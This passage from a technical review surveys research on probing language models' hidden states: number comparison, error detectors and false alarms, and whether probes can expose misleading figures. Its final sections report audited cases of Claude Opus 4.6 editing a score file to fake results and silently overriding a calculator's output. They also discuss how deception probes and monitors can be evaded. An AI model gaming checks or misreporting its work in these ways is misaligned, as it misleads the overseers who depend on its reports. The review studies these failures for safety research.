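| Qwen3 8B | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 86.7% | 89.7% |
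| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| Average | 91.6% | 94.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced most of the improvement, raising average accuracy from 57.3% to 91.6%. The probe loss added 3.2 points, and about half of that gain came from one model, the DeepSeek version of Qwen. Llama 3.1 got slightly worse, with about ten more wrong answers out of 1,600.

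Yuchi and colleagues conclude that better internal knowledge leads to better answers. Their experiment doesn't quite show this, because both parts of the loss teach the model the same fact about each pair, so the probe loss may have helped simply as a second training signal. A loss that rewarded accurate magnitudes instead of accurate comparisons brought no improvement, which they think is because the magnitudes were already easy to decode. The gain came from training on the comparison, so it isn't evidence that a better sense of magnitude improves the answers.

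### The argument for hidden knowledge

The title of the study says that language models know more about numbers than they can say. As an argument about a model that answers wrongly, this needs four premises:

1. A probe can decode the correct comparison from the model's hidden states.
2. The model made the comparison, and the probe only reads the result.
3. The prompt gives the model a fair chance to answer.
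4. The scores from which the model picks its answer do not contain the comparison.

If all four are true, the model has the answer internally and can't express it. If only the last is false, the information does reach the output, and the problem is how the model turns scores into an answer. The same argument comes up whenever a probe succeeds where a model fails, for example when the probe finds the correct sum but the model gives a wrong one.

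The probes ranked 93% to 99% of unseen pairs correctly, which is strong evidence that the ranking can be decoded from the last hidden state. It is harder to show that the model itself made the comparison. If that state held log a and log b in separate entries, a linear probe could subtract one from the other even if the model never did. The probe could likewise add the logarithms of a number and its unit without the model having added them.

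The results on close pairs count against this explanation, because the classification probe could rank numbers that could not be ranked by comparing their separately decoded sizes. But those sizes were decoded from the numerals' tokens, and the last token may encode them more precisely.

The probe may also have relied on digits. Yuchi and colleagues generated a fixed number of pairs for each length, so both numbers in a pair apparently had the same number of digits. If so, the exponent doesn't affect the answer. For example, comparing 5.7 with 5.8 is enough to rank 5.7 × 10^2 and 580. Testing the probe on pairs such as 9.1 × 10^1 and 580, where the smaller number has the larger leading digit, would show whether it relies on magnitude.

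Hindupur and colleagues showed that at least one model makes such comparisons between plain numbers, but nobody has traced how a model compares numbers written in different notations.

### Whether the prompt is a fair test

Llama 2 and Mistral almost always answered with the second number, regardless of the numbers' values. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the two numbers in the solved example, Llama 2 switched too, always choosing the position that held the example's answer. (The example's answer comes first in the study's printed prompt but second according to its error analysis.) Llama 2 was evidently copying the answer's position from the example, so its score of 50.8% is almost no evidence of how well it can compare numbers. Mistral and one of the DeepSeek models showed the same tendency more weakly. A position preference also weakened Cacioli's evidence for a gap between orderly hidden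 states and poor comparisons.

More examples helped every model, with little further gain after about five. Five examples, with the correct answer alternating in position, removed the position preference in Llama 2, OLMo 2 and Mistral. Yuchi and colleagues emphasise the results with one example because they think a model should be able to compare numbers without being taught how. That standard is reasonable for judging a model's usefulness but poor for deciding whether the model can express a comparison at all.

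The researchers also trained and tested the probes on the question alone, whereas the models wrote their answers to prompts that included a solved example. The table of results therefore pairs a hidden state from one run with an answer from another. If the example distracted a model, its internal comparison might have been harder to decode in the run that produced the wrong answer.

The models tested by Yuchi and colleagues made no errors when both numbers were in the same notation, but small changes in wording can affect even such comparisons. Levy and Geva asked Llama 3 8B to complete sentences such as "between 121 or 171, the larger number is:". The two numbers always differed in one digit, and the model got 3% to 8% of the comparisons wrong, most often when the hundreds digit differed. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) investigates the hypothesis that a well-known mistake of Llama 3.1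 8B Instruct, saying that 9.11 is larger than 9.8, depends on the format of the prompt.

Scoring can also be unfair. In Atta-Duncan's study, the original scoring program rejected answers in the form 8.23 × 10^3, although the instructions didn't rule them out. Most of the apparent collapse in accuracy on scientific notation disappeared once the program accepted that form.

### A misplaced threshold

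A model that must answer YES or NO picks YES when its output margin, the score of YES minus the score of NO, is above 0. Suppose three true statements have margins of 5, 4.5 and 4, and three false ones have margins of 3.5, 3 and 2. The model answers YES to all six and gets three right. But every true statement has a higher margin than every false one, so the AUC of the margin is 1, and a threshold of 3.75 instead of 0 would make all six answers correct.

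In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found a real case of this kind. They gave Qwen3 models the premises of a logical argument and asked whether a conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. They trained probes on 29 of the 30 types of argument and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this for every type.

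| Measure | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when choosing the higher score, YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the output margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 0.6B model answered YES every time, so its written answers did not distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones. A probe did, with an AUC of 0.964. This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it looks, because the output margin, which requires no probe or training, already had an AUC of 0.887, about five sixths of the distance from guessing to the probe. The margins were all positive, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above the threshold. Moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0% on types of argument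 that the researchers had not used to choose it.

Finding the new threshold did not require labelled examples. Half of the conclusions were known to be valid, so placing the threshold at the median margin also gave 81.0%. But the right position depends on the prompt, and a threshold chosen for one phrasing worked less well for others, especially where the margins had shifted by a different amount.

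The 8B model also wrote neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 replies. Choosing whichever word had the higher score avoided these failures and gave 94.3%, and fitting a threshold did not improve on that. An evaluation based only on written replies would rank the 8B model below the 4B model, although the 8B model's margins and probes were at least as good.

Solved examples seem to improve accuracy largely by shifting the margins. With four examples in the prompt, the 0.6B model's average margin fell from 4.6 standard deviations above the threshold to almost exactly on it, and accuracy rose to 81.9%. The AUC hardly changed, from 0.880 to 0.893 on the same questions. When the model could reason in writing before answering, its accuracy reached 90.2%, higher than any threshold achieved, so the reasoning probably added new computation.

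Villuri and colleagues also tested five models from three families while varying the wording of the question, the answer words and their order. In the 90 versions with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from the threshold (rank correlation −0.93). The AUC of the margin, which measures how well it separates valid from invalid conclusions, varied much less. So the prompt mostly affected where the margins lay.

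### Three ways to fail

When written answers are no better than guessing, Villuri and colleagues distinguish three types of failure by comparing the margin with a probe:

| Type | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What could correct the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | High | High | A different threshold |
| Misalignment | Near 0.5 | High | A change to the hidden states |
| Absence | Low | Low | Neither of these |

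In a misaligned model, the hidden state contains the answer in a direction that has little effect on the output scores. Only this type of failure fits the full argument for hidden knowledge. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2025) describes such failures in five models. Linear probes could often predict the correct choice when the model answered incorrectly, and the directions the probes used were not aligned with those that determined the model's prediction.

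Absence means only that a linear probe detected no signal. To check that their method could detect one, Villuri and colleagues invented a grid task. An ant starts at the origin and makes a series of moves, such as 3 units left and 2 units up, and the model must judge whether a given final position is correct. Every wrong position was the true end of another path, so the position alone did not reveal whether it was correct. In the logic task, by contrast, a probe given only the conclusions still had an AUC of 0.817, so some invalid conclusions must have looked implausible even without the premises.

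On the grid task, which involves numbers, Qwen3 0.6B again answered YES every time. For paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, both close to chance, so there was almost nothing to recover. For paths of two or three moves, the AUCs were 0.587 and 0.704. The margin's gain over chance on these shorter paths was only about two fifths of the probe's, compared with five sixths on the logic task, so a misplaced threshold explained less of the problem on the grid task. In Qwen3 1.7B, however, the margin on the grid task had an AUC of 0.799, and moving the threshold raised accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%.

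One result fits none of the three types. When Qwen3 4B had to answer "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, the AUC of its margin fell to 0.03 with one order of the options, which means the margin separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but in reverse. No choice of threshold can correct this, but swapping the two answers would.

Other work also suggests that thresholds explain part of such gaps. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (Yan, Wang and Pan, 2026) tested Qwen3.5 models on logic problems whose answers were true, false or unknown. Qwen3.5 9B chose "unknown" for 999 of 1,000 problems. Adding one constant to the score of "true" and another to the score of "false" raised its accuracy from 33% to 60%, but a probe reached 83%. The constants came from a different set of problems, so better ones might have closed more of the gap.

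In the study by Villuri and colleagues, the probe's advantage over the margin shrank as the models got larger, from 0.076 in the 0.6B model to 0.008 in the 8B model. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, found a gap that did not shrink. They gave 80 questions about cause and effect to models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt contradicted common sense, for example by stating that smoking prevents lung cancer. At least 97% of the time, probes found the answer that the prompt supported, while the models' answers were right 35% to 53% of the time. These figures compare probes with answers, not with the ranking of the output margins, so they don't show whether the failure was miscalibration or misalignment.

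### Whether thresholds explain the number results

Llama 2 and Mistral chose the second number almost every time, much as Qwen3 0.6B always answered YES. If the scores of the two candidate answers still reflected which number was larger, correcting for this preference would reveal it. Extra examples removed the position preference and improved the answers, which also suggests that the preference was hiding information about which number was larger.

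But a preference for one position probably doesn't explain all the errors. Qwen3 8B was right 70% of the time, while its probe was almost always right. If a position preference were the only cause of its errors, the model would get nearly every question right when the larger number was in the favoured position, and about 40% right when it was in the other. Yuchi and colleagues don't list Qwen3 8B among the models with a position preference. But a preference for one notation could have the same effect, and their results don't rule that out.

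Even with several examples, the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models answered at near chance when the numbers differed by less than about 7%. The classification probes also got worse on close pairs, but in four models they were still much more accurate than comparing decoded sizes. In those four models, part of the gap between the probes' accuracy and the models' own may remain after the examples correct the position preference.

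*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* shows how the output margin itself can be wrong when a model compares lengths or masses. The margin in Qwen3 4B depended mainly on separate cues from the numbers and the units, so most mistakes occurred where the two cues pointed to opposite answers and nearly cancelled out. Moving a threshold can't put these cases in the right order. The study did not test whether a probe could decode the correct answer in them, so they could be examples of either misalignment or absence.

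Researchers could settle much of the question for mixed notations with the models that Yuchi and colleagues used, because those models are open and their output scores are available. They would score both numerals as possible answers, present each pair in both orders, and correct for notation and the number of tokens in each numeral. They could then compare the margin between the two scores with a probe on the same prompts. If the margin ranked the pairs nearly as well as the probe, the models' wrong answers would come from a misplaced threshold. If the margin's AUC stayed near 0.5, the comparison would be missing from the output scores, as the argument for hidden knowledge requires.

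## Detecting wrong results from hidden states

If hidden states can contain the right answer when a model gives a wrong one, a probe might be able to warn that a result is wrong. An arithmetic error detector is a probe that makes this prediction, usually from the hidden state just before the model writes the result. It could rely on several kinds of information:

- the answer the model is about to write
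- the correct answer, if the hidden state also contains it
- a general sign of error, such as a difficult sum or a close contest between two digits

A detector can flag an error by decoding from the hidden states both the answer the model is about to give, such as 745, and the correct answer, 645. It can also rely on a general sign of likely error without decoding either number. For example, it could flag 4,999 + 3,001 just because the carry is uncertain. Only a detector that decodes the correct answer supports the claim that the model had the right result internally.

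### Three-digit sums

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) built detectors for the mistakes Gemma 2 2B made when adding pairs of three-digit numbers with totals below 1,000. The probes read the hidden state at "=" and predicted only the first digit of the result. The model got that digit wrong in all but one of its 3,329 incorrect answers, out of about 320,000 sums.

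The researchers selected 800 sums, balanced between right and wrong answers, and used 70% of them for training. Some probes learned to predict the digit the model wrote, and others the digit it should have written. They compared four designs:

- A circular probe reads the digit from its position on a 10-cycle.
- A logistic probe computes a separate score for each digit and picks the highest.
- A small neural network also scores the ten digits, but can combine the entries of the hidden state in more complex ways.
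- A linear probe predicts the digit as a quantity and rounds it.

The linear probe did poorly at every layer. The other three probes predicted both the digit the model wrote and the correct digit with over 90% accuracy in the last layers. A probe that detected only the model's answer would have predicted the correct digit about half the time, so the hidden state must contain more than that answer.

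Sun and colleagues then built five detectors. Some flag a sum as wrong when a probe for the written digit and a probe for the correct digit give different digits. Another is a single neural network trained directly to predict whether the model was right. Most exceeded 90% accuracy and the best reached about 95%, compared with 50% for guessing. Results were similar for subtraction, for numbers of up to five digits and for Phi-3, a model with 3.8 billion parameters.

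The network trained directly on right and wrong answers may work without comparing two digits. In Qwen3 4B, addition errors cluster where the carry is uncertain. If Gemma's do too, many of the wrong sums would resemble 352 + 347 = 699, where a small error changes the first digit, while most of the correct sums would not. The detector could then get much of its accuracy from recognising such sums. The study compares its detectors only with guessing, not with predictions based on the sum's difficulty or the output margin between the two most likely digits, so it doesn't show how much the hidden states add to these simpler signals.

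### Does the probe do the sum itself?

A probe could also find the correct digit by learning to add the two original numbers, even if the hidden state contains nothing else. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained neural-network probes at layer 5 of 26 to recover the digits of both numbers, with 88% to 100% accuracy depending on the digit. Yet probes for the correct result worked well only in much later layers. The researchers argue that if those probes were doing the addition, they should have succeeded as soon as the two numbers were readable.

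This makes it unlikely that the probes did the whole sum, but they may have done part of it. Learning to add is harder than learning to read a digit, and each probe had only 560 training examples. A probe that could not learn addition at layer 5 might still finish a sum that the model had partly computed by layer 25. For example, the hidden state at layer 25 might contain the total of the hundreds digits and a rough total of the rest. Sun and colleagues favour a similar explanation, in which the probes refine partial, noisy information about the result.

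As a control, researchers could train the same probe to predict something the model doesn't need to compute, such as the first digit of the first number plus twice the second. If the probe did nearly as well, it would be doing much of the arithmetic itself. The study also did not change the hidden states that the probes read, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probes found in them.

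### Word problems and second attempts

Sun and colleagues next took addition-only problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, and gave them new three-digit numbers. Gemma had to write each step as an equation. Detectors trained only on plain sums were about 85% accurate at telling right steps from wrong ones, nearly matching detectors trained on the word problems.

The researchers' choice of steps may have made detection easier. They took the first step from each solution without mistakes and the first wrong step from every other solution. The wrong steps could therefore come later, when running totals are larger, and a detector could benefit from that difference.

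In free-form reasoning, the best detector's accuracy fell to 72%. Probes could still predict the digit Gemma was about to write with up to 87% accuracy, but could predict the correct digit with only up to 69% accuracy.

The researchers also used a detector to trigger corrections. When it flagged a step, they added a message saying that the step looked suspicious and had the model redo it. The detector flagged 200 of 685 steps, and 178 of those 200 were wrong. Even with the best messages, Gemma corrected only 21 of the 178 (11.8%).

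Four of the five messages changed none of the 22 steps that were flagged despite being solved correctly. This is encouraging, but 22 cases are too few to rule out harm. Even if re-prompting made 10% of correct steps wrong, there would be about a one in ten chance that all 22 stayed correct.

### Correct results behind wrong answers

Štefánik and colleagues trained a sinusoidal probe at every layer to predict the whole correct result rather than its first digit. These probes match a hidden state to the wave pattern of each number. The table shows the paper's findings, apparently for Llama 3.2 3B.

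| | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer is correct | 100% | 99.8% | 90.4% | 5.9% |
| Probe finds the correct result when the model is wrong | – | 56.8% | 26.3% | 94.4% |
| Probe misses the correct result when the model is right | 1.4% | 0.03% | 26.1% | 5.9% |

In its table about probes, the study labels the first row just "accuracy", but this must be the model's own accuracy, because the text gives the same figure for the model's multiplication. The 5.9% in the last row may be a coincidence or a copying error.

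The second row counts a success if the probe finds the correct result at any layer. This is lenient, because someone using the detector would not know which layer to rely on. The subtraction figure is also based on very few errors, because the model gets only 0.2% of subtractions wrong.

The probe would be a poor detector of multiplication errors. Out of 1,000 products, the model gets about 904 right and 96 wrong. The probe fails to find the correct result for about 236 of the 904. Flagging every answer that the probe could not confirm would therefore cause about 236 false alarms and catch at most 96 errors.

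Division is the strangest case because, if the last figure is accurate, the probe finds the correct result about 94% of the time whether the model's answer is right or wrong. The model may calculate the result but fail to write it, perhaps because the prompt leads it to continue differently. Or the probe may be doing part of the division itself. The table doesn't show which explanation is correct.

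Štefánik and colleagues also steered three models towards correct results. For every number from 0 to 999, they constructed a hidden state that the probe would decode as that number. When a model had answered a question wrongly, they blended the constructed state for the correct result into the model's own hidden state. At the best layers, this corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors.

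The researchers had to know the correct answer to choose the steering direction, and they picked the best blending strength for each layer. The method therefore can't repair errors when the correct answer is unknown, but it does show that the encoding the probe reads can influence the output. Steering towards wrong numbers would be a useful comparison. If the correct result were much easier to produce than a wrong one, that would suggest the model had already computed it.

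Štefánik and colleagues also tried an intervention that did not require knowing the answer. They used probes to find layers after which a correct result was often no longer readable, then removed these layers one at a time. Accuracy improved in four of six tests, including multiplication, where it rose from 90.4% to 92.9%. The researchers say the method is limited because the probes found few correct results in the lower layers to begin with.

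### Why models miss errors they could recompute

Small models often fail to check sums without the help of a probe, even when they can add. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied why in *The Validation Gap*. They gave four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters short solutions to word problems and asked them whether each one was valid.

The models often detected solutions that contradicted themselves, such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." They did much worse when the solution repeated the error and concluded that Jane has 16 apples. Each test paired a wrong solution with a correct one, and Qwen2.5 1.5B classified both correctly in only 12% of pairs with a repeated error. Yet all four models always gave the right result when they had to complete the sum.

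Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the judgments to "consistency heads", attention heads in the lower and middle layers that respond when the digits of the result match those of the final answer. When they replaced the outputs of six of these heads with outputs from a prompt containing a contradiction, Qwen detected many more of the repeated errors.

The correct sum became readable only in later layers, after this comparison. The researchers therefore added the layer 22 hidden state at the first digit of the stated result to the layer 1 hidden state at the second digit. Accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points. This is good evidence that the later state contains information the model could use for checking but normally computes too late. The evidence covers only sums of two single-digit numbers.

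### When the result forms

A detector also has to read the hidden states at the right moment. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) investigated when results become readable during step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). The study tested nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters on problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Separate linear probes predicted A and B at every token and layer.

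| | Before the written reasoning | During it |
|---|---|---|
| B, which takes one step | 29% to 67% | 95% to 100% |
| A, which takes two steps | 18% to 26% | 93% to 100% |

Before the reasoning, the figure for A was almost exactly 17.8% in five of the nine models, whose probes may have just picked the most common answer. So there was little sign of a finished answer before the models began to write. A usually became readable only in the last equation, shortly before the model wrote it.

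Patching supported this timing. In Qwen2.5 7B, replacing hidden states in the written steps with states from another problem often changed the final answer to that problem's answer. Replacing those in the problem statement had little effect. The influence was also local, as the model relied on the most recent place where a needed value appeared. (The researchers kept the written steps fixed in these tests, so they did not examine what determines the steps.)

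Kudo and colleagues also looked at mistakes by Llama 3.2 3B. In one example, B should have been 4 but the model wrote 0, although the probe had predicted 4 at an earlier token. They report that this happened often but don't give a rate, and they don't know what caused the change.

Other evidence suggests that a finished answer is not present throughout the reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes patching hidden states from written reasoning into runs where the model had to answer directly. On average, only 17% of these states in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen2.5 7B produced the correct answer.

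A detector for step-by-step arithmetic would therefore have to check each result as the model computes it. Checking every step gives the detector more chances to catch an error, but also to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 10% of correct steps, independently of one another, about 65% of flawless ten-step solutions will contain at least one flag.

### Reasoning models

Researchers studying larger models and models trained to reason at length have mostly looked for a general sign of correctness. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) tested six open reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Such models often propose an answer, then check it or try another approach. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each intermediate answer was correct.

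For a reasoning model based on Llama 3.1 8B, the probe had an AUC of 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on harder maths problems and 0.67 on logic puzzles. A probe trained on GSM8K reached only 0.56 on the logic puzzles, barely above chance, so part of what it had learned was specific to maths. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the AUC was above 0.9 on competition maths, but the test had only 25 problems.

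The probes saved computation. Stopping the 8-billion-parameter model once the probe gave an answer a high probability of being correct cut the text it generated by 24%, while accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 88.2%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models have information about correctness that they don't use efficiently.

A probe may also rely on signs visible in the text. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, using Qwen3 4B and 8B on hard maths problems. Their probe predicted with an AUC of 0.81 whether the final answer would be correct. A classifier that used only features of the written reasoning, such as sentence lengths and how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model, so the hidden states added only a little information.

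The probe also missed many errors. Some wrong solutions were recoverable until a particular step, after which new continuations almost never reached the right answer. In the 8B model, the probe rated 81% of these solutions as more likely right than wrong. Subhnil and colleagues also trained probes to find that step. No single probe beat a rule that guessed the step's position from the solution's length, but averaging five probes did in one of two versions.

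Probes can also pick up question difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studied a 2.6-billion-parameter reasoning model that runs its layers four times for each token. On logic problems, a probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning predicted success with an AUC of 0.758. On a second set of questions, simple features of the question combined with the model's confidence in its tokens predicted success about as well as the probe. But when given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time, so difficulty did not fully explain its predictions.

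Kirin also found a mistake in an earlier test on GSM8K. The test cut off each solution where the correct number first appeared, to keep the answer out of the probe's input. The end point therefore depended on whether the model had reached that number, which could help the probe predict whether the answer was right.

### False alarms

Researchers tested most of these detectors on data with far more errors than normal use would produce. Sun and colleagues tested theirs on a set of sums in which about half the answers were wrong, but Gemma gets only about 1% of such sums wrong. When errors are rarer, a larger share of a detector's flags are false alarms.

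Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and a detector is 90% accurate on both right and wrong answers. It flags 18 of the 20 wrong answers. It also flags 10% of the 980 correct ones, which is 98. Only 18 of the 116 flags are real, or about 16%. In general,

share of flags that are real = e·d / (e·d + (1 − e)·f)

where e is the share of answers that are wrong, d is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags, and f is the share of correct answers that it flags. With d = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the results for 1,000 answers are:

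| Wrong answers | Real flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500, as in the balanced tests | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 59, Gemma's rate on equations in word problems | 53 | 94 | 36% |
| 20 | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 10, about Gemma's rate on plain sums | 9 | 99 | 8% |

If 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the detector catches 18 of them, it can flag no more than 18 of the 980 correct answers, or 1.8%, for at least half of its flags to be real errors. A higher threshold could achieve this, but the detector would then miss more errors, and accuracy on a balanced test does not show how many.

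False alarms matter less if responding to a flag takes little work and does no harm. Recalculating the 116 flagged answers would catch 18 of the 20 errors, with less work than recalculating all 1,000.

### Recomputing the result

For a written sum, however, there is little reason not to check every answer. A few lines of code can read "352 + 347 = 799" and recompute the total. This program would catch all 20 errors with no false alarms, and it would also work on closed models. Sun and colleagues had Gemma write its steps as equations, which made them easy both to probe and to check with code.

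Hidden states could be more useful where checking the arithmetic in code can't reveal an error. A model may state a total in prose without giving the numbers behind it, or estimate a quantity for which no formula exists. It may also solve the wrong problem. If a question requires subtracting 59 from 95 and the model writes "95 + 59 = 154", code that checks the addition will find no mistake. A probe that only compares the written sum with the correct sum would also miss the error, but a more general sign of error in the hidden states might reveal it.

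Code also can't show what the model represented internally when it gave a wrong number. A reliable probe for the correct result might distinguish a model that never computed the right number from one that computed it but wrote a different one. Even that would not establish that the model intended to mislead.

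## Whether hidden states could expose a misleading number

A model can give a misleading number without making an arithmetic mistake. Suppose an airport handles 40 million passengers a year, but a model asked for the number answers 60 million. The answer looks the same whether the model has the fact wrong, is guessing, is going along with the person who asked, or has a better estimate that it doesn't give.

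### Four reasons for a wrong figure

Here, a model holds an estimate if its hidden states contain a magnitude that affects its answers about the quantity. The table shows what the model might hold when it answers 60 million.

| Reason | The model's estimate |
|---|---|
| Mistake | About 60 million |
| Guess stated too firmly | Anything from 20 to 180 million |
| Figure shifted to please the user | 40 million at first, but about 60 million after the user suggested 70 million |
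| Lie | Still 40 million |

Comparing the model's internal estimate with its answer could expose only a lie, because the other cases involve no gap between the two. If the model changes its answer to agree with the user but its estimate stays at 40 million, that is still a lie. Someone has to look up the true number to catch a mistake, and a probe for overconfident guesses would have to read the model's uncertainty as well as its best estimate.

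A gap between the number in a model's hidden states and the number it writes doesn't prove that the model intended to mislead, since it could have written the wrong number by accident. A model can also mislead while giving the right number, as Claude did when it added 36 and 59 correctly but described a method it hadn't used.

### What a detector would need

Comparing the answer with a probe's reading would expose a lie only under these conditions:

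1. The model forms an estimate.
2. The probe reads that estimate, not a number in the prompt or the answer the model is about to give.
3. The probe stays accurate when the model misleads.
4. The gap between the estimate and the answer is larger than the probe's error.

The first condition can fail if a model playing the airport's publicist produces a flattering figure without estimating the real one.

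### Numbers that never reach the text

Models can at least compute numbers without writing them. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied several of Anthropic's Claude models with a tool called the Jacobian lens. Unlike a probe, the lens needs no labelled examples. It measures how a small change to a hidden state would affect the model's last layer, averaged over 1,000 text samples:

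J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

Here h(l, t) is the hidden state of token t at layer l, and h(final, t′) is the final hidden state of the same token or a later one. The fraction describes how much h(final, t′) changes when h(l, t) changes slightly. Multiplying a hidden state by J(l) lets the model's output step turn it into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the hidden state generally makes the model more likely to write, now or later.

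When Claude Opus 4.5 received the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", it wrote only the answer, 49. But the lens ranked 21 first about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 slightly later, and 49 only near the end. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also uses these intermediate numbers, since replacing 21 with 63 in its hidden states made 133 (63 × 2 + 7) the leading answer.

In another experiment, which is closer to the case of a concealed estimate, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and, at later layers, "seven". So a model can represent a number while it writes about something else.

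The lens also missed numbers that the model was using. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of limited width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but the lens showed no counts. The researchers then used the lens's directions to change any count in the forties to one in the sixties, and the line break did not move. When they asked for the length of a line, counts appeared in the lens, and the same change turned the answer from 46 into 65.

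Numbers were also harder to change than other concepts. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues asked a model simple questions about countries, months, animals and small numbers, then swapped one item for another in the hidden states. At normal strength, the swap produced the intended answer in 42 of 48 cases for countries and in none of 48 for numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the part of the hidden state that the lens can read, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them. The lens also works with single tokens, so it can't show a figure such as 41.7 million as one item.

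### Estimate or planned answer?

A probe trained only on honest answers can't reliably meet the second condition. When an honest model is about to write "40 million", its estimate and its planned answer are the same number, so a probe could learn to read either one and be equally accurate in training. If the model later estimated 40 million but planned to write 60 million, a probe that had learned to read the planned answer would output 60 million and fail to reveal the discrepancy.

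Sun and colleagues could train separate probes for the digit Gemma wrote and the correct digit in addition problems because they knew both. For an estimate, the true figure is unsuitable as a label because the model's internal estimate may differ from it. The best available label is the model's answer to a prompt that gives it no reason to mislead.

Researchers could also use honest tasks in which the answer differs from the estimate. If they ask for one and a half times the airport's passenger numbers, a model that estimates 40 million should answer 60 million. But a test also has to include actual lies, because a linear probe could pass the honest tasks by subtracting the multiplier in the prompt from the planned answer on a logarithmic scale. This method would fail on a lie, where the prompt contains no multiplier.

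### Misleading figures in Anthropic's audits

The closest evidence on real misleading figures comes from the workspace study's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, the model had to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that contained the score. The lens showed "realistic" in the sentence where the model decided to make the edit, and "manipulation" as it typed the false percentile values.

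In another test, researchers rigged the model's calculator to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning that it had replaced the calculator's result. In what appears to be the same case or a very similar one, the lens showed "hiding" before the wrong result arrived and "secret" just after it.

A third test used a geometry problem whose answer is 24. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly derived 24 but kept writing 48, in increasingly frustrated language, and finally answered 48.

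None of these is a clear case of a model stating one estimate while representing another internally. In the calculator test, 491 was both the model's own result and its answer, so a detector would find no gap, although the answer was misleading about where the number came from. In the geometry test, the two numbers differed by a factor of two, but the model was trying to write 24 and failing, and the correct number was visible in its reasoning. In the score test, the lens showed words about manipulation rather than the true percentiles.

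A word such as "manipulation" may be a more practical warning than a decoded estimate, because it doesn't require reading a magnitude precisely. But such words can also come from the situation, as when Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues attribute "hiding" to instructions that described the model's use of tools as private. These are also a few selected cases, so they can't show how often the lens would miss a false figure or raise a false alarm.

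The researchers also gave lens readings to an automated auditor, which had to judge 18 claims about what the model was representing in six transcripts. On four of the six, including the calculator and geometry tests, it did about as well as an auditor using a more resource-intensive tool that describes hidden states in sentences. In another transcript, a user asked for a random odd number, but the model had seen a rule that rewarded even numbers and answered 42. The auditor with lens readings scored 4.5 out of 10 on that transcript, while the other auditor scored 10. The correct answers came from the study that introduced the sentence-based tool, so the scores partly measure agreement between the two tools rather than accuracy.

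Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that monitoring with the lens would be enough. They point out that a well-practised misaligned behaviour might bypass what the lens can read, as line breaking does.

Probes designed to detect deception can also miss some kinds of it. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) reports that probes flagged a "liar" model 96% of the time but could not clearly distinguish a "fanatic" model from an ordinary one. Probes could similarly miss a misleading number if a model convinced itself that 60 million was correct, because its internal estimate would then match its answer.

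### Forecasts that change for unstated reasons

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested whether hidden states reveal influences that a model's reasoning leaves out. They studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3 8B trained further on forecasting. It reads news articles, reasons in writing, then gives an answer and a stated confidence. Probes used hidden states from the reasoning to predict whether the forecast would be correct.

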